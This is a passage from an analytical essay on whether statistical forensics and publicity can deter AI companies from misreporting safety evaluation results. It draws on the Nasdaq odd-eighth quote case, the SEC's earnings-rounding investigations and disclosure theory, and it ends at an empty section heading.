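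The EU also has a better way to check companies' claims, because the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can fine a company that refuses access. It has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. But the duty to give accurate information applies to what a company tells the Commission. That duty doesn't cover a misleading score that appears only in a launch announcement, although the Commission could ask for the results behind it.

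New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closer to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and lets the state's Attorney General sue over false statements. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it could cover a misleading evaluation result that bears on catastrophic risk, but probably not an inflated coding score.

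| Law | Highest fine | Evaluation claims it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Statements about catastrophic risk |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Claims likely to deceive the public |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Results the company gives the Commission |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Statements about catastrophic risk |
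| FTC Act | Usually none for a first deceptive claim | Claims that mislead consumers |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against advertised scores that SB 53 does not cover. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each over 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026, *Scoop*). The FTC wants marketing materials and records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also plans to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting.

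The request for marketing materials could bring benchmark claims into the investigation, but none of these reports mentions suspected misreporting of scores. State lawsuits have also focused on broader assurances. In June, for example, the Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

The FTC has acted on a misleading accuracy figure before. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general-purpose text. That 45-point gap is more than twenty times the 2-point inflation in the GPQA example. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without evidence, and the order included no fine.

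## Nasdaq dealers after the 1994 study of their quotes

In May 1994, US newspapers reported that two economists had found a strange pattern in the prices dealers quoted on the Nasdaq stock market. Within a day, dealers in several of the largest stocks abandoned the pattern, and the gap between their buying and selling prices fell by almost half. The government had not yet opened an investigation, so in Becker's terms, the dealers were reacting to a penalty they expected.

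### Why even eighths keep the spread wide

A Nasdaq dealer, or market maker, quotes a price at which it will buy a stock (the bid) and a higher price at which it will sell (the ask). Several dealers compete in each stock, and the inside spread is the difference between their highest bid and lowest ask. Small investors usually trade at those two prices, so the spread is a cost to them and income for the dealers.

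In 1994, dealers quoted most stocks in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Prices such as $20 1/4 and $20 1/2 are even eighths, while $20 1/8 and $20 3/8 are odd eighths. If every dealer uses only even eighths, all their prices are multiples of 25 cents, so the spread between the bid and the higher ask is at least 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 at that spread, compared with $125 if one dealer had raised the bid or lowered the ask by an eighth.

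### The missing quotes

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no odd-eighth quotes for 70 of them, including Apple. When an odd-eighth quote did appear, it typically lasted less than two minutes (*Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms*, Los Angeles Times, 1994).

Christie and Schultz then looked for innocent explanations. Traders might prefer rounder prices because they make negotiation easier, or dealers might need wider spreads on stocks that are riskier or harder to sell. They tested whether a stock's price, trading volume, volatility and market value could predict whether it lacked odd-eighth quotes. They concluded that these explanations failed, which raised the question of whether dealers were colluding implicitly, each avoiding odd eighths on the understanding that the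 others would too. They told the Los Angeles Times that they had no conclusive proof of collusion.

Outsiders had ample statistical power to detect the pattern. About 45% of quotes in the study's comparison sample from the older exchanges were odd eighths. The SEC later put the figure below 1.6% for the most active Nasdaq stocks that showed the pattern. Suppose an outsider checks ten independent quotes and flags a stock if at most one is an odd eighth. The test would flag an ordinary stock 2.3% of the time and a stock with the Nasdaq pattern 99% of the time. Successive quotes are not independent, but dealers changed them many times a day, and the SEC had more than 18 million quote changes to analyse.

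### What changed overnight

Newspapers first reported on the study on May 26, 1994. The next day, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd-eighth quotes, and average spreads fell by nearly 50%, according to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994). Dealers in Apple made the same change on the following trading day. Almost all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft changed their quotes together.

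Besides the newspaper coverage, dealers faced pressure from their own industry that week. On May 24, about a hundred traders had met at the offices of the investment bank Bear Stearns to discuss wide spreads. According to the SEC, the head of their trade association quoted from the study and warned that regulators or Congress would act if dealers did not. Officials from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry body that ran and policed Nasdaq, added that companies might move their shares to the New York Stock Exchange. The trader who first narrowed his spread in Apple credited this meeting. Traders at the firm that first narrowed its spread in Microsoft cited a recent stock split, and a trader in Cisco said on tape that he had acted to get back at that firm.

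Nasdaq's rules also limited each dealer's spread, the gap between its own bid and ask, to 125% of the average of the three narrowest spreads in the stock. Once three dealers had cut their spreads from 75 cents to 50, the others had to cut theirs to 62.5 cents or less. That makes the dealers' moving together weaker evidence of collusion than it first appears.

The publicity probably mattered more than the finding. The NASD had a draft of the study in late 1993, and some dealers knew of it early in 1994, months before they changed anything.

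Most other stocks did not change overnight. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, examined 2,182 stocks. The share with odd eighths in more than a quarter of their quotes rose from 37% in May to 38% in June, in line with the existing trend, and reached 46% by December. On one tape, a head trader who expected narrower spreads to hurt profits said he would not start the change himself and that "we might as well milk it for as long as we can".

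The change was much larger over two years. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) covers 224 of the most heavily traded stocks. Nearly 70% of these had virtually no odd-eighth quotes before the publicity, but only about 15% did by March 1996. The average inside spread fell from 44 cents in December 1993 to 32 cents. By then dealers also faced lawsuits, two federal investigations and a critical newspaper series, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the study.

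### Tapes, lawsuits and settlements

Investors filed the first class actions on May 27, the day after the story broke. The Department of Justice opened its investigation that summer. It questioned more than 225 people under oath and listened to about 4,500 hours of traders' phone calls that some firms had routinely recorded.

Traders described a rule that Christie and Schultz could not detect because they lacked data on individual dealers' spreads. A dealer whose own spread was 75 cents or more was supposed to quote only in even eighths. To use an odd eighth, it first had to narrow its spread, which increased the risk of having to make unwanted trades. Dealers who broke the rule could expect complaints by phone, and some rivals refused to trade with them. Dealers wanted the rule followed because they generally filled their own customers' orders at the best price anyone quoted, so one dealer's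 better price reduced the others' profits.

Investigators could also compare the dealers' public quotes with their prices on Instinet, a private trading system closed to ordinary investors. Many of the same dealers traded the same stocks there, and they used odd and even eighths about equally often. They could offer a better price on Instinet without having to offer it to the public.

The Department of Justice found no evidence of an express agreement "in a smoke-filled room", but it argued that the dealers' shared commitment to the rule was illegal price-fixing. In July 1996 it sued 24 firms and proposed a settlement with them the same day. The firms admitted nothing. The proposed order included no fine, but it required them to record and listen to a sample of their traders' calls, and it allowed government lawyers to arrive unannounced and listen in.

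In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which had known of evidence for the rule by 1990 but failed to investigate it properly. Without admitting or denying the findings, the NASD committed $100 million to better surveillance and enforcement. The SEC also criticised research the NASD had sponsored. One contract with an outside economist allowed the NASD to block publication by paying $1,000, a power similar to the veto that Anthropic held over METR's review.

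The dealers made their largest payment, $925 million, to settle the class action, according to Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* New trading rules followed from January 1997. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) explain that the most important one added dealers' orders on private networks such as Instinet to Nasdaq's public best prices.

### The case against collusion

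Many economists were not convinced that the dealers had colluded. The Financial Economists Roundtable's *Statement on The Structure of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (1995) points out that successful cartels usually have few members and keep newcomers out. As many as 60 dealers traded the most active Nasdaq stocks, and any qualified firm could join them. The Roundtable accepted, however, that spreads were substantially wider on Nasdaq than on the New York Stock Exchange and that ordinary economic factors did not explain the difference. It suggested that Nasdaq's structure might explain it.

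In the mechanism Godek proposed, brokers could send orders to a favoured dealer who had promised to match the best price, even if another dealer was quoting it. A dealer who offered a better price might therefore win no extra business, and would have little reason to offer one. Godek also repeated Christie and Schultz's statistical test on 2,486 stocks. This time, price, volume and volatility did help predict which stocks lacked odd eighths. The model classified 87% of the stocks correctly, compared with 66% for guessing that every stock lacked them.

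This is a good explanation of wide spreads, but the model's success is only weak evidence against collusion. If dealers set wider spreads on expensive and volatile stocks and then followed the rule that traders described, price and volatility would still predict which stocks lacked odd eighths. Godek's mechanism also doesn't explain why dealers would need to phone rivals to complain.

Godek notes that prices have also fallen around antitrust lawsuits that the defendants eventually won. A company may change its behaviour under scrutiny because it is guilty or because it wants to avoid years of proving its innocence, which complicates any forensic test.

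The longest-running dispute concerns stocks that left Nasdaq for another exchange. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes*, studied 472 of them. After the move, spreads fell much more for stocks that had lacked odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq than for the others. If the wide spreads had reflected the real costs of trading those stocks, they should have stayed relatively wide.

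Benston objected that many stocks in the comparison group already had spreads of about 12.5 cents, the minimum on both markets, so these had almost no room to fall. He removed those stocks and 21 thinly traded ones with very wide spreads. With these stocks excluded, the cost of a trade fell by 0.96% of the share price for the even-eighth group and 1.05% for the rest among stocks that moved before the publicity, a difference that chance could easily explain. He also found no sign that the gap between the groups narrowed after May 1994, as it should have if the publicity had ended a successful conspiracy.

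Benston's objection is reasonable, but his correction removes about two-thirds of the comparison group and leaves an unusual set of stocks. Both economists had ties to the case. Barclay was an expert witness for the investors, and the NASD had hired Benston in 1995 to review the two original papers, though not to write his own, which the *Journal of Financial Economics* rejected.

*The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) favours the explanation that dealers coordinated their quotes. Christie and Schultz studied 67 stocks in which dealers began using odd eighths and 58 in which they stopped. Dealers often switched within a day, faster than the underlying costs of trading would normally change.

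Benston accepts that some dealers apparently tried to fix prices, but he disputes whether they succeeded and how many took part. The tapes and testimony are strong evidence that the rule existed and that dealers enforced it. How much it cost investors is less certain. Christie and Schultz could detect the pattern from public quotes, but finding its cause required subpoenas.

### Would publicity work on AI companies?

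Anyone with market data could check the finding and see the next day whether dealers had responded. AI companies release far less evidence, and an outsider may wait months for a company's next model report.

The Nasdaq pattern was also too clear to dismiss as noise, unlike the gap of about one point between companies' GPQA Diamond scores and Epoch AI's. Some gaps in tests of dangerous capabilities are as striking as the missing odd-eighth quotes, but they involve only a few models and have several possible causes. An omission, such as the risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards, is easier to prove.

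Dealers knew they could stop the criticism by quoting odd eighths. Doing so cost them money (one trader predicted that monthly profits of 600 would fall to 400), but it took seconds and everyone could see it. An AI company can add a missing risk tier or correct a mislabelled figure almost as easily. But if outsiders suspect that it has understated a model's ability to help with weapons, it may need weeks of further testing, and a higher score might still not satisfy them because nobody knows the true one.

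The legal threat was unusually strong too. Price-fixing was plainly illegal, and US antitrust law lets injured customers sue for three times their losses. Investors could calculate those losses from their trading records. SB 53's fines are small and only the state can seek them, while the EU's larger fines mainly punish companies for misleading the Commission. Without a strong legal threat, public data and a visible pattern may not change companies' behavior quickly. Companies that rounded their reported earnings responded to similar research much more slowly than the dealers did.

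AI companies also have no equivalent of Nasdaq's limit on spreads, which forced other dealers to narrow theirs once three had done so. If three AI companies began publishing more detailed results, the others would not have to do the same.

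## Earnings rounding and the SEC's use of a forensic study

In October 2009, two researchers at Stanford University reported evidence that many US companies raise their profits slightly so that a published figure rounds up. SEC staff read the study, wrote to companies about their rounding and, in September 2020, announced the first two fines. More than five years after the study appeared, at least four companies made adjustments that the SEC later penalised. Nasdaq dealers, by contrast, had changed their quotes within a day of the publicity about them.

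### Why 4s go missing

Companies report earnings per share (EPS), their profit divided by their number of shares, to the nearest cent. AlixPartners' *Four Is the Loneliest Number* gives the example of a company that earns 22.4 cents per share and reports 22. An extra tenth of a cent per share, or $100,000 in profit for a company with 100 million shares, would raise the reported figure to 23. Investors often buy shares in companies that beat analysts' forecasts by even a cent and sell shares in those that fall short, according to Fox Business' *SEC probes whether companies rounded up earnings*.

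If managers don't nudge earnings per share (EPS), each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in the tenths-of-a-cent place about 10% of the time. If they turn 4s into 5s, there will be too few 4s. In *Quadrophobia*, Grundfest and Malenko (2009) named this pattern after the underrepresented digit. Company filings give EPS only in whole cents, so they had to recalculate the unrounded figures (Advisor Perspectives, *Quadrophobia*, 2010).

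The study's early data covered 22,460 companies from 1980 to 2006, according to The Stanford Daily. A later version ran to 2013, and Davis Polk's *Quarterly EPS Guidance Targeted, and Quadrophobia Allegedly Investigated* reports that 4s made up only 8.5% of the digits in it. Chance would produce 10%, so about 15% of the expected 4s were missing. That version used 951,612 quarterly reports, according to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer. Even with half that many, the standard error would be about 0.04 percentage points, so a shortfall of 1.5 points is far too large to be chance.

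The pattern is also unlikely to be a quirk of the data, because other financial figures don't show it. A loss looks smaller if the figure rounds down, so managers of loss-making companies have a reason to turn 5s into 4s. The *Online Appendix for “Quadrophobia”* shows that in loss-making quarters 4s are slightly more common than expected, at 10.3%, and the digits from 5 to 9 are less common than expected.

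None of this shows that anyone broke the law. Accounting rules give managers some discretion over when to recognise revenue and expenses, so an adjustment that lifts EPS over a rounding threshold can be legal. The appendix suggests that companies make these adjustments partly through accruals, which are entries for income or costs not yet received or paid. It reports no link between missing 4s and real changes to the business, such as lower research spending. Such changes would be hard to make in the short time between calculating EPS and announcing it.

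Still, Grundfest and Malenko found that companies with a history of few 4s were more likely to later issue restatements (corrections to earlier accounts), face SEC enforcement and be sued by investors in class actions. The journal version, *Quadrophobia* (2022), with Yao Shen as a third author, reports the same links. It also found that the pattern was stronger where executives' pay depended more on the share price, and especially strong where rounding up allowed a company to meet analysts' expectations.

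### How many quarters it takes

Grundfest told The Stanford Daily that it was statistically very hard to use the pattern to judge whether one company would get into trouble. If an honest company has a 10% chance of a 4 in each profitable quarter, and quarters are independent, its chance of having no 4s in n quarters is:

0.9ⁿ

This first falls below 5% at 29 quarters, when it is 4.7%. A company that reports quarterly needs more than seven years to produce that many, and longer if it makes a loss in some quarters.

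| Profitable quarters | Chance of no 4s if honest | Chance of no 4s if the company rounds up half of them | Honest companies with no 4s, out of 5,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 81% | 3,609 |
| 9 | 39% | 63% | 2,131 |
| 29 | 4.7% | 23% | 259 |
| 48 | 0.6% | 9% | 35 |

The last column uses the approximate number of US-listed companies. Even after 12 years, about 35 honest companies would have no 4s by chance. One version of the researchers' score looks back at only four profitable quarters, so it would flag about two-thirds of honest companies. That score can still be informative about large groups, because a small difference in risk shows up clearly across thousands of companies.

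Most AI companies issue fewer reports than that. OpenAI would reach 29 in about four and a half years at its recent pace, but a company that published only two in 17 months would need about 20 years. The digit test also relies on knowing roughly how often an honest company should report a 4, and nobody has an equivalent baseline for model reports, such as how often honestly reported virology scores should fall just below a threshold.

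### From a working paper to the first charges

The SEC started asking companies about rounding eight years after the working paper. In November 2017 it asked Interface, a carpet manufacturer, for information about its "rounding practices" from 2014 to 2017, according to a company filing quoted in Robbins LLP's *Interface, Inc. (TILE) Misled Shareholders About its Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting*. The request was voluntary, but three subpoenas followed.

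In 2018, Fox Business reported that the SEC had sent inquiries to at least ten companies about adjustments that could push earnings per share higher, and that the agency's economists had replicated parts of the study. Malenko said that rounding might not be fraud but signalled "a certain aggressive approach to accounting practices".

On September 28, 2020, the SEC (2020) announced the first two cases from its EPS Initiative, which uses data analysis to look for signs of manipulated earnings. Interface agreed to pay $5 million, and Fulton Financial, a Pennsylvania bank group, agreed to pay $1.5 million. Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

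In the Interface case, the SEC needed a lot of evidence besides the digits in reported earnings per share (EPS). According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Interface, Inc* (2020), a first draft of the accounts for the third quarter of 2015 put EPS two cents below the analysts' forecast of 31 cents. The controller, Gregory Bauer, told staff to find "a pick up of about 740k", and they cut the recorded cost of a stock grant by $628,000, which still left EPS just short. Bauer and the chief financial officer, Patrick Lynch, then had staff reverse $225,000 that the company had set aside for a consultant's bonus, though it still owed the money. That added 0.2 cents to EPS, just enough for it to round up to 31.

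According to the SEC, Interface should have reported EPS of 27 cents. It inflated its EPS by two to four cents in each of five quarters, so the final small adjustment accounted for little of the inflation. Someone looking only at the digits would have seen that adjustment but could not have measured the rest of the inflation.

To bring charges, the SEC had to find entries that broke accounting rules and connect them to the people who ordered them, which it did using emails, draft accounts and internal forecasts. It did not have to prove deliberate fraud, because some of the charges require only negligence, and those over record-keeping and internal controls don't require intent at all. A case under SB 53 might be harder to bring because that law has a good-faith exception.

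Even with subpoenas, investigators could not simply rely on the records they received. Interface employees gave the SEC documents that appeared to support the entries but had not existed when staff made the entries. One employee certified altered documents as original business records. The company reported the problem to the SEC when it found out.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Fulton Financial Corporation* (2020) describes how the bank kept a $1.3 million allowance against the value of an asset for two quarters, although its own stated method no longer supported one. A search for inflated earnings could easily miss this, because the allowance made profits look lower while the bank was meeting forecasts anyway. Fulton released the allowance in the next quarter, adding a cent to earnings per share that would otherwise have fallen short of forecasts. A manager had also asked the outside valuation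 expert whether there was any way to lower an estimate that was higher than the bank wanted. The expert lowered it within hours, and Fulton didn't tell its auditor about the original figure. An AI company could similarly ask a contractor to reconsider a high score on a dangerous capability test, and outsiders would see only the second score.

The SEC has not explained exactly what its software looks for. CFO Dive, summarising a Wall Street Journal report from 2021, describes a search for missing 4s in about a dozen years of quarterly reports. *Data Analytics Gives SEC Enforcement Edge On Earnings*, a law firm's article in Law360, infers from the first three cases that the software looks for a run of quarters with earnings close to analysts' forecasts, followed by a sudden drop. The third case, against Healthcare Services Group in 2021, concerned the company's failure to record lawsuit costs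 on time. The SEC may well use both signals. Its letter to Interface about rounding suggests that the study influenced at least that investigation.

### Choosing whom to investigate

An investigator can use a signal to decide which companies to examine even if it is too weak to prove that any one of them did wrong. Suppose that 2% (an illustrative figure) of the 5,500 listed companies round up every 4, that the rest never do, and that all have 29 profitable quarters. An investigator who flags every company with no 4s will flag all 110 that round up and about 254 honest ones. Only 30% of her flags are correct, so she cannot fairly punish anyone on this evidence. But if she writes to ten flagged companies, about three of them should be rounding up, compared with an average of 0.2 if she picked ten companies at random.

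If the 110 companies round up only half of their 4s, the share of flags that are correct falls to about 9%, which is still more than four times the 2% she would get by choosing at random. An honest company that gets a letter has to spend time answering it, but this harms it much less than a wrongful fine would.

Epoch AI's GPQA check would be a weaker screen, because it flags a score inflated by 2 points only about twice as often as an uninflated one. A regulator with the power to demand records would also hardly need a screen to choose which companies to examine, since there are only about a dozen frontier AI companies and it could examine them all. A screen for suspicious scores might be more useful, because a single model report can contain hundreds of scores and re-running every test would be expensive.

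Such a screen would need testing first. Grundfest and Malenko could check theirs against decades of restatements, enforcement actions and lawsuits, but there is no comparable record of AI companies that misreported their scores. (Even in finance, the check became less clean once the SEC began using 4s to choose its targets, since missing 4s may now predict enforcement partly because the SEC looks for them.)

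### Did companies stop?

The working paper did not stop every company. The SEC's cases against Interface and Fulton concern accounts from 2015 to 2017. *Atlanta-Based Pest Control Company, Former CFO Charged with Improper Earnings Management* (SEC, 2022) reports that Rollins agreed to pay $8 million over adjustments in 2016 and 2017 that were large enough to round its EPS up to the next cent, almost exactly the practice the study described. The SEC (2023) also charged Gentex, which agreed to pay $4 million, over bonus adjustments between 2015 and 2018. Most of this conduct came before the news reports of 2018, and all of it came before the first fines, so it can't show whether enforcement deterred anyone.

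The share of 4s has stayed low in later versions of the study. Validea's *Look For The Number 4 in Quarterly Earnings* gives a figure of 8.7% across more than 15,000 companies, and the journal version, some of whose data run to 2021, calls the pattern persistent. But these results pool many years, so they reveal little about recent behaviour. Suppose the share had been 8.5% from 1980 to 2013 and then returned to the 10% expected without manipulation until 2021. Weighting each year equally, the overall average would be 8.8%, so a figure of 8.7% is compatible with either almost complete reform or very little.

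A direct test would be easy. If 15,000 profitable quarterly reports are available each year, comparing the year before the first fines with the year after them would reliably detect a change of about 1 percentage point, so a return from 8.5% to 10% would be clear. The comparison would not prove that the fines caused the change, because the pandemic and other events also affected profits in that period.

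It is unclear how active the EPS Initiative is now. The five cases described here brought in $24.5 million in company penalties between 2020 and 2023, a small sum for a programme that covers thousands of companies. SEC enforcement slowed in 2025. Brattle's *Evidence of SEC Enforcement Activity Around SEC Leadership Changes* (2025) counts 21 enforcement releases in May of that year, compared with a monthly average of 71 since late 2012. That count covers every kind of case, so the SEC may have kept screening earnings reports while announcing fewer actions overall.

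The people involved may have had more to lose than their employers. Lynch and Bauer paid only $70,000 and $45,000, but the SEC also barred them from practising before it as accountants. They could apply for reinstatement after one and three years respectively. An executive who saw this might stop adjusting the accounts, or he might learn to avoid the screen, which is easy. He could leave a 4 alone in any quarter when an extra cent would not affect whether the company met its forecast. The share of 4s would then rise, even though he was still rounding up whenever it mattered.

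## Less precise reporting as a response to scrutiny

US-listed companies have to publish their earnings per share to the cent, which is why outsiders could count the missing 4s. AI companies face no such rule, so one that worries about forensic tests can announce that its model is "below the threshold" and leave out the score. Replacing a precise disclosure with a vaguer one, called coarsening, can make bias impossible to detect. But companies also have other reasons to become vaguer, and the record from 2023 to 2026 only partly fits the idea that they are hiding from scrutiny.

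### How coarsening defeats a test

Suppose twenty companies each publish a score on a dangerous capability test, and all the scores fall between 40% and 50%, just below a threshold of 50%. If the companies are honest, each score is equally likely to be in the upper or lower half of that range. If some companies retested until a score just above 50% fell just below it, each score is more likely to be in the upper half, say with an 80% chance. An outsider who flags the industry when at least 15 of the 20 scores exceed 45% will flag an honest industry 2.1% of the time and a biased one 80% of the time.

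Suppose the companies publish only "below the threshold". Honest and biased industries then produce the same twenty statements, so any rule that flags one also flags the other. The outsider could flag industries at random 5% of the time, but the test would then have a 5% false-positive rate and 5% power. Collecting more reports of the same kind doesn't help, because power equals the false-positive rate whenever bias doesn't change the probability of what companies publish.

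Verdicts still give outsiders a little information if they know what share of models should be above the threshold. If fair testing would put one model in ten above it, honest companies would still report twenty "below" verdicts in a row 12% of the time. The run would have to reach 29 before its probability fell below 5%, a common cutoff for suspicion. Nobody knows the right share for AI models, and it presumably changes as they improve.

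An independent re-run can contradict a company's verdict that a model is below a threshold only if the model is really above it. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a company's weak elicitation gave 38% where fair testing would have given 48%. A re-run could expose the 10-point gap if the company had published its score, but if it published only the verdict, the re-run would confirm it. The bias may do no harm at this launch, since the verdict is right, but the model is 2 points below the threshold rather than 12, and readers don't know that the next model will probably cross it. If the threshold is also defined in words rather than as a number, even a high re-run score may not settle the question, as in the dispute over what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

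### The transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the longest record of what AI companies disclose, gives each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025.

Much of that fall comes from changes in the index. Its team wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged, often making the requirements stricter. It also scored a different set of companies, including four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged 21.5 points. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by about 6 points, from 55 to 49, and the stricter requirements could account for all of that.

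Some companies did withdraw information, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but not its 2025 one. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with its model card for Gemini 2.5. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

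The index mostly records whether a company disclosed something, so it is a poor measure of whether reporting has become less precise. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that measures precision more directly. It scores 186 release reports on seven social impacts, including bias, privacy and environmental effects. A vague mention scores 1, a concrete result 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret it 3. A company that replaces a well-documented result with a vague sentence therefore drops from 3 to 1.

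Meta did this with its tests for bias and stereotypes. It scored 3 for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then 1 for Llama 3, 0 for the next two releases and 1 for Llama 4. Across all companies, the average for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. These averages are noisy because the 2022 figure covers only four models. The average for bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and was back at 1.09 the next quarter.

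Outsiders' reports on the same subjects averaged 2.62, compared with 0.72 for the developers' own. The comparison somewhat favors outsiders, because a study of bias can be expected to describe it in detail, whereas a release report has many other subjects to cover.

### Biology tests in successive reports

Reports on biological weapons vary in precision, sometimes within the same document. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared seven companies' reporting on biological and chemical risks. Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, with human and AI scores for comparison. Google gave moderate detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with numbers for multiple-choice benchmarks and qualitative findings from experts. DeepSeek reported nothing for R1.

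Meta's reporting became vaguer. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3 described a trial in which pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, and reported no significant benefit from using the model. For Llama 4, Meta mentioned expert-designed tests of whether the model could help attackers, but the Future of Life Institute found no account of their methods or scope in its November 2025 edition. Without those details, outsiders can't question the size of the tests or try to repeat them, as they could with the Llama 3 trial.

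Anthropic kept publishing exact scores but reduced their role in its decisions about safeguards. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 sets two thresholds for a pair of long virology tasks. A score below 50% would rule out the need for stronger safeguards known as ASL-3, and one above 80% would count as evidence that the model needed them. Opus 4.6 scored 79% and 90%. The July card for Claude Opus 5 reports 80.2% and 87.2% on the same tasks, but describes a score above 80% only as "notable". By then Anthropic was already applying ASL-3 safeguards, so little depended on the result.

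Anthropic changed one numerical threshold in its own favour. In another trial, biologists used the model to write a protocol for making a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Fewer failures mean a more dangerous model. Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but the February card lowered this to 1.8 after further analysis and talks with experts. Participants averaged 6.6 failures with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the model before it, so neither model would have crossed either threshold. But a later model could now average between 1.8 and 4.5 failures without triggering the warning, and readers can see this only because Anthropic published both thresholds.

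Anthropic ran no trials with human participants and no expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, for Opus 5. It said the model was no more capable overall than one it had already assessed. But the card also includes new, harder tests. One compared models' ability to predict and design RNA sequences with that of 57 people from the US job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic plotted most of the individual runs, so readers can see the spread as well as the best result.

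On these automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as the more restricted Mythos 5, and sometimes better. But Anthropic judged it less capable of helping with novel weapons, citing a small experiment in which the models had 24 hours to run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its single run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in the other, after getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic's conclusion may be right, but it depends on three runs and a description of how the models behaved. A forensic test of the published scores would miss that evidence.

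Something similar happened with automated AI research. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on the Opus 4.6 card, notes that the model sped up one program 427-fold in an experimental set-up, above the 100-fold threshold. Anthropic then relied mainly on the staff survey that METR later criticised. It still published scores on the task, although by April a higher score was very unlikely to change the verdict. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by hugobowne, lists a 399-fold speedup for Mythos Preview that month, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6 in the standard set-up.

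### When readers treat silence as bad news

In theory, a company shouldn't benefit from vague reporting. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers will assume the worst about a product if its seller could prove how good it is but stays silent.

Suppose five companies have tested their models for a dangerous capability and scored 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, where a low score is good for the company. They can withhold a score but can't lie about it. If nobody publishes, readers assume each company scored the average, 50. The companies with 10 and 30 therefore gain by publishing. The remaining three scores average 70, so the company with 50 publishes too. The last two average 80, so the company with 70 also publishes. Readers can then work out that the last company has a bad score, so it gains nothing by withholding it.

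Vague statements fail for the same reason. A sceptical reader assumes "below 50%" means 49%, because a company that scored 20% would have published that figure.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails if readers can't tell whether a silent company has a result to hide. For example, the group could also include five companies that never ran the test and would have averaged 50. Once the companies with 10, 30 and 50 have published, the seven silent ones average (70 + 90 + 5 × 50) / 7 = 58.6. The company with 70 would look worse if it published, so it stays silent. Robert Verrecchia had shown in 1983 that companies may also stay silent if publishing itself harms them, even if readers know that every company has a result. If publishing does as much harm as a score 15 points worse, the company with 70 would fare as if it had scored 85. Readers would assume 80 if it didn't publish,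 so it stays silent.

| Situation | Scores published | Scores withheld | What readers assume about silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has tested and publishing is free | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Five other companies have not tested | 10, 30, 50 | 70, 90 | 58.6 |
| Publishing costs the equivalent of 15 points | 10, 30, 50 | 70, 90 | 80 |

The company with 90 gains most from the presence of untested companies, because readers treat it as 31 points safer than it is. The untested companies lose out, because readers assume they are about 9 points worse than they are.

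Readers may also be less sceptical than the theory requires. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in the US before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Low-fat dressings already carried labels, while many of the fattiest did not. Once every bottle needed a label, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so some shoppers had apparently not guessed that a dressing without a label was probably high in fat.

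AI companies easily meet Dye's condition. Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 index tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch. Readers can't tell whether each of the other nine got bad results, got good results it didn't bother to publish, or didn't test. Anthropic removes some of this doubt by stating that it ran no human trials for Opus 5, because that statement would be a lie if it had run one and hidden a bad result. Companies also have a reason not to publish the risks they find, since doing so may help someone sue them, as Wan and colleagues point out.

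### Whether scrutiny caused the changes

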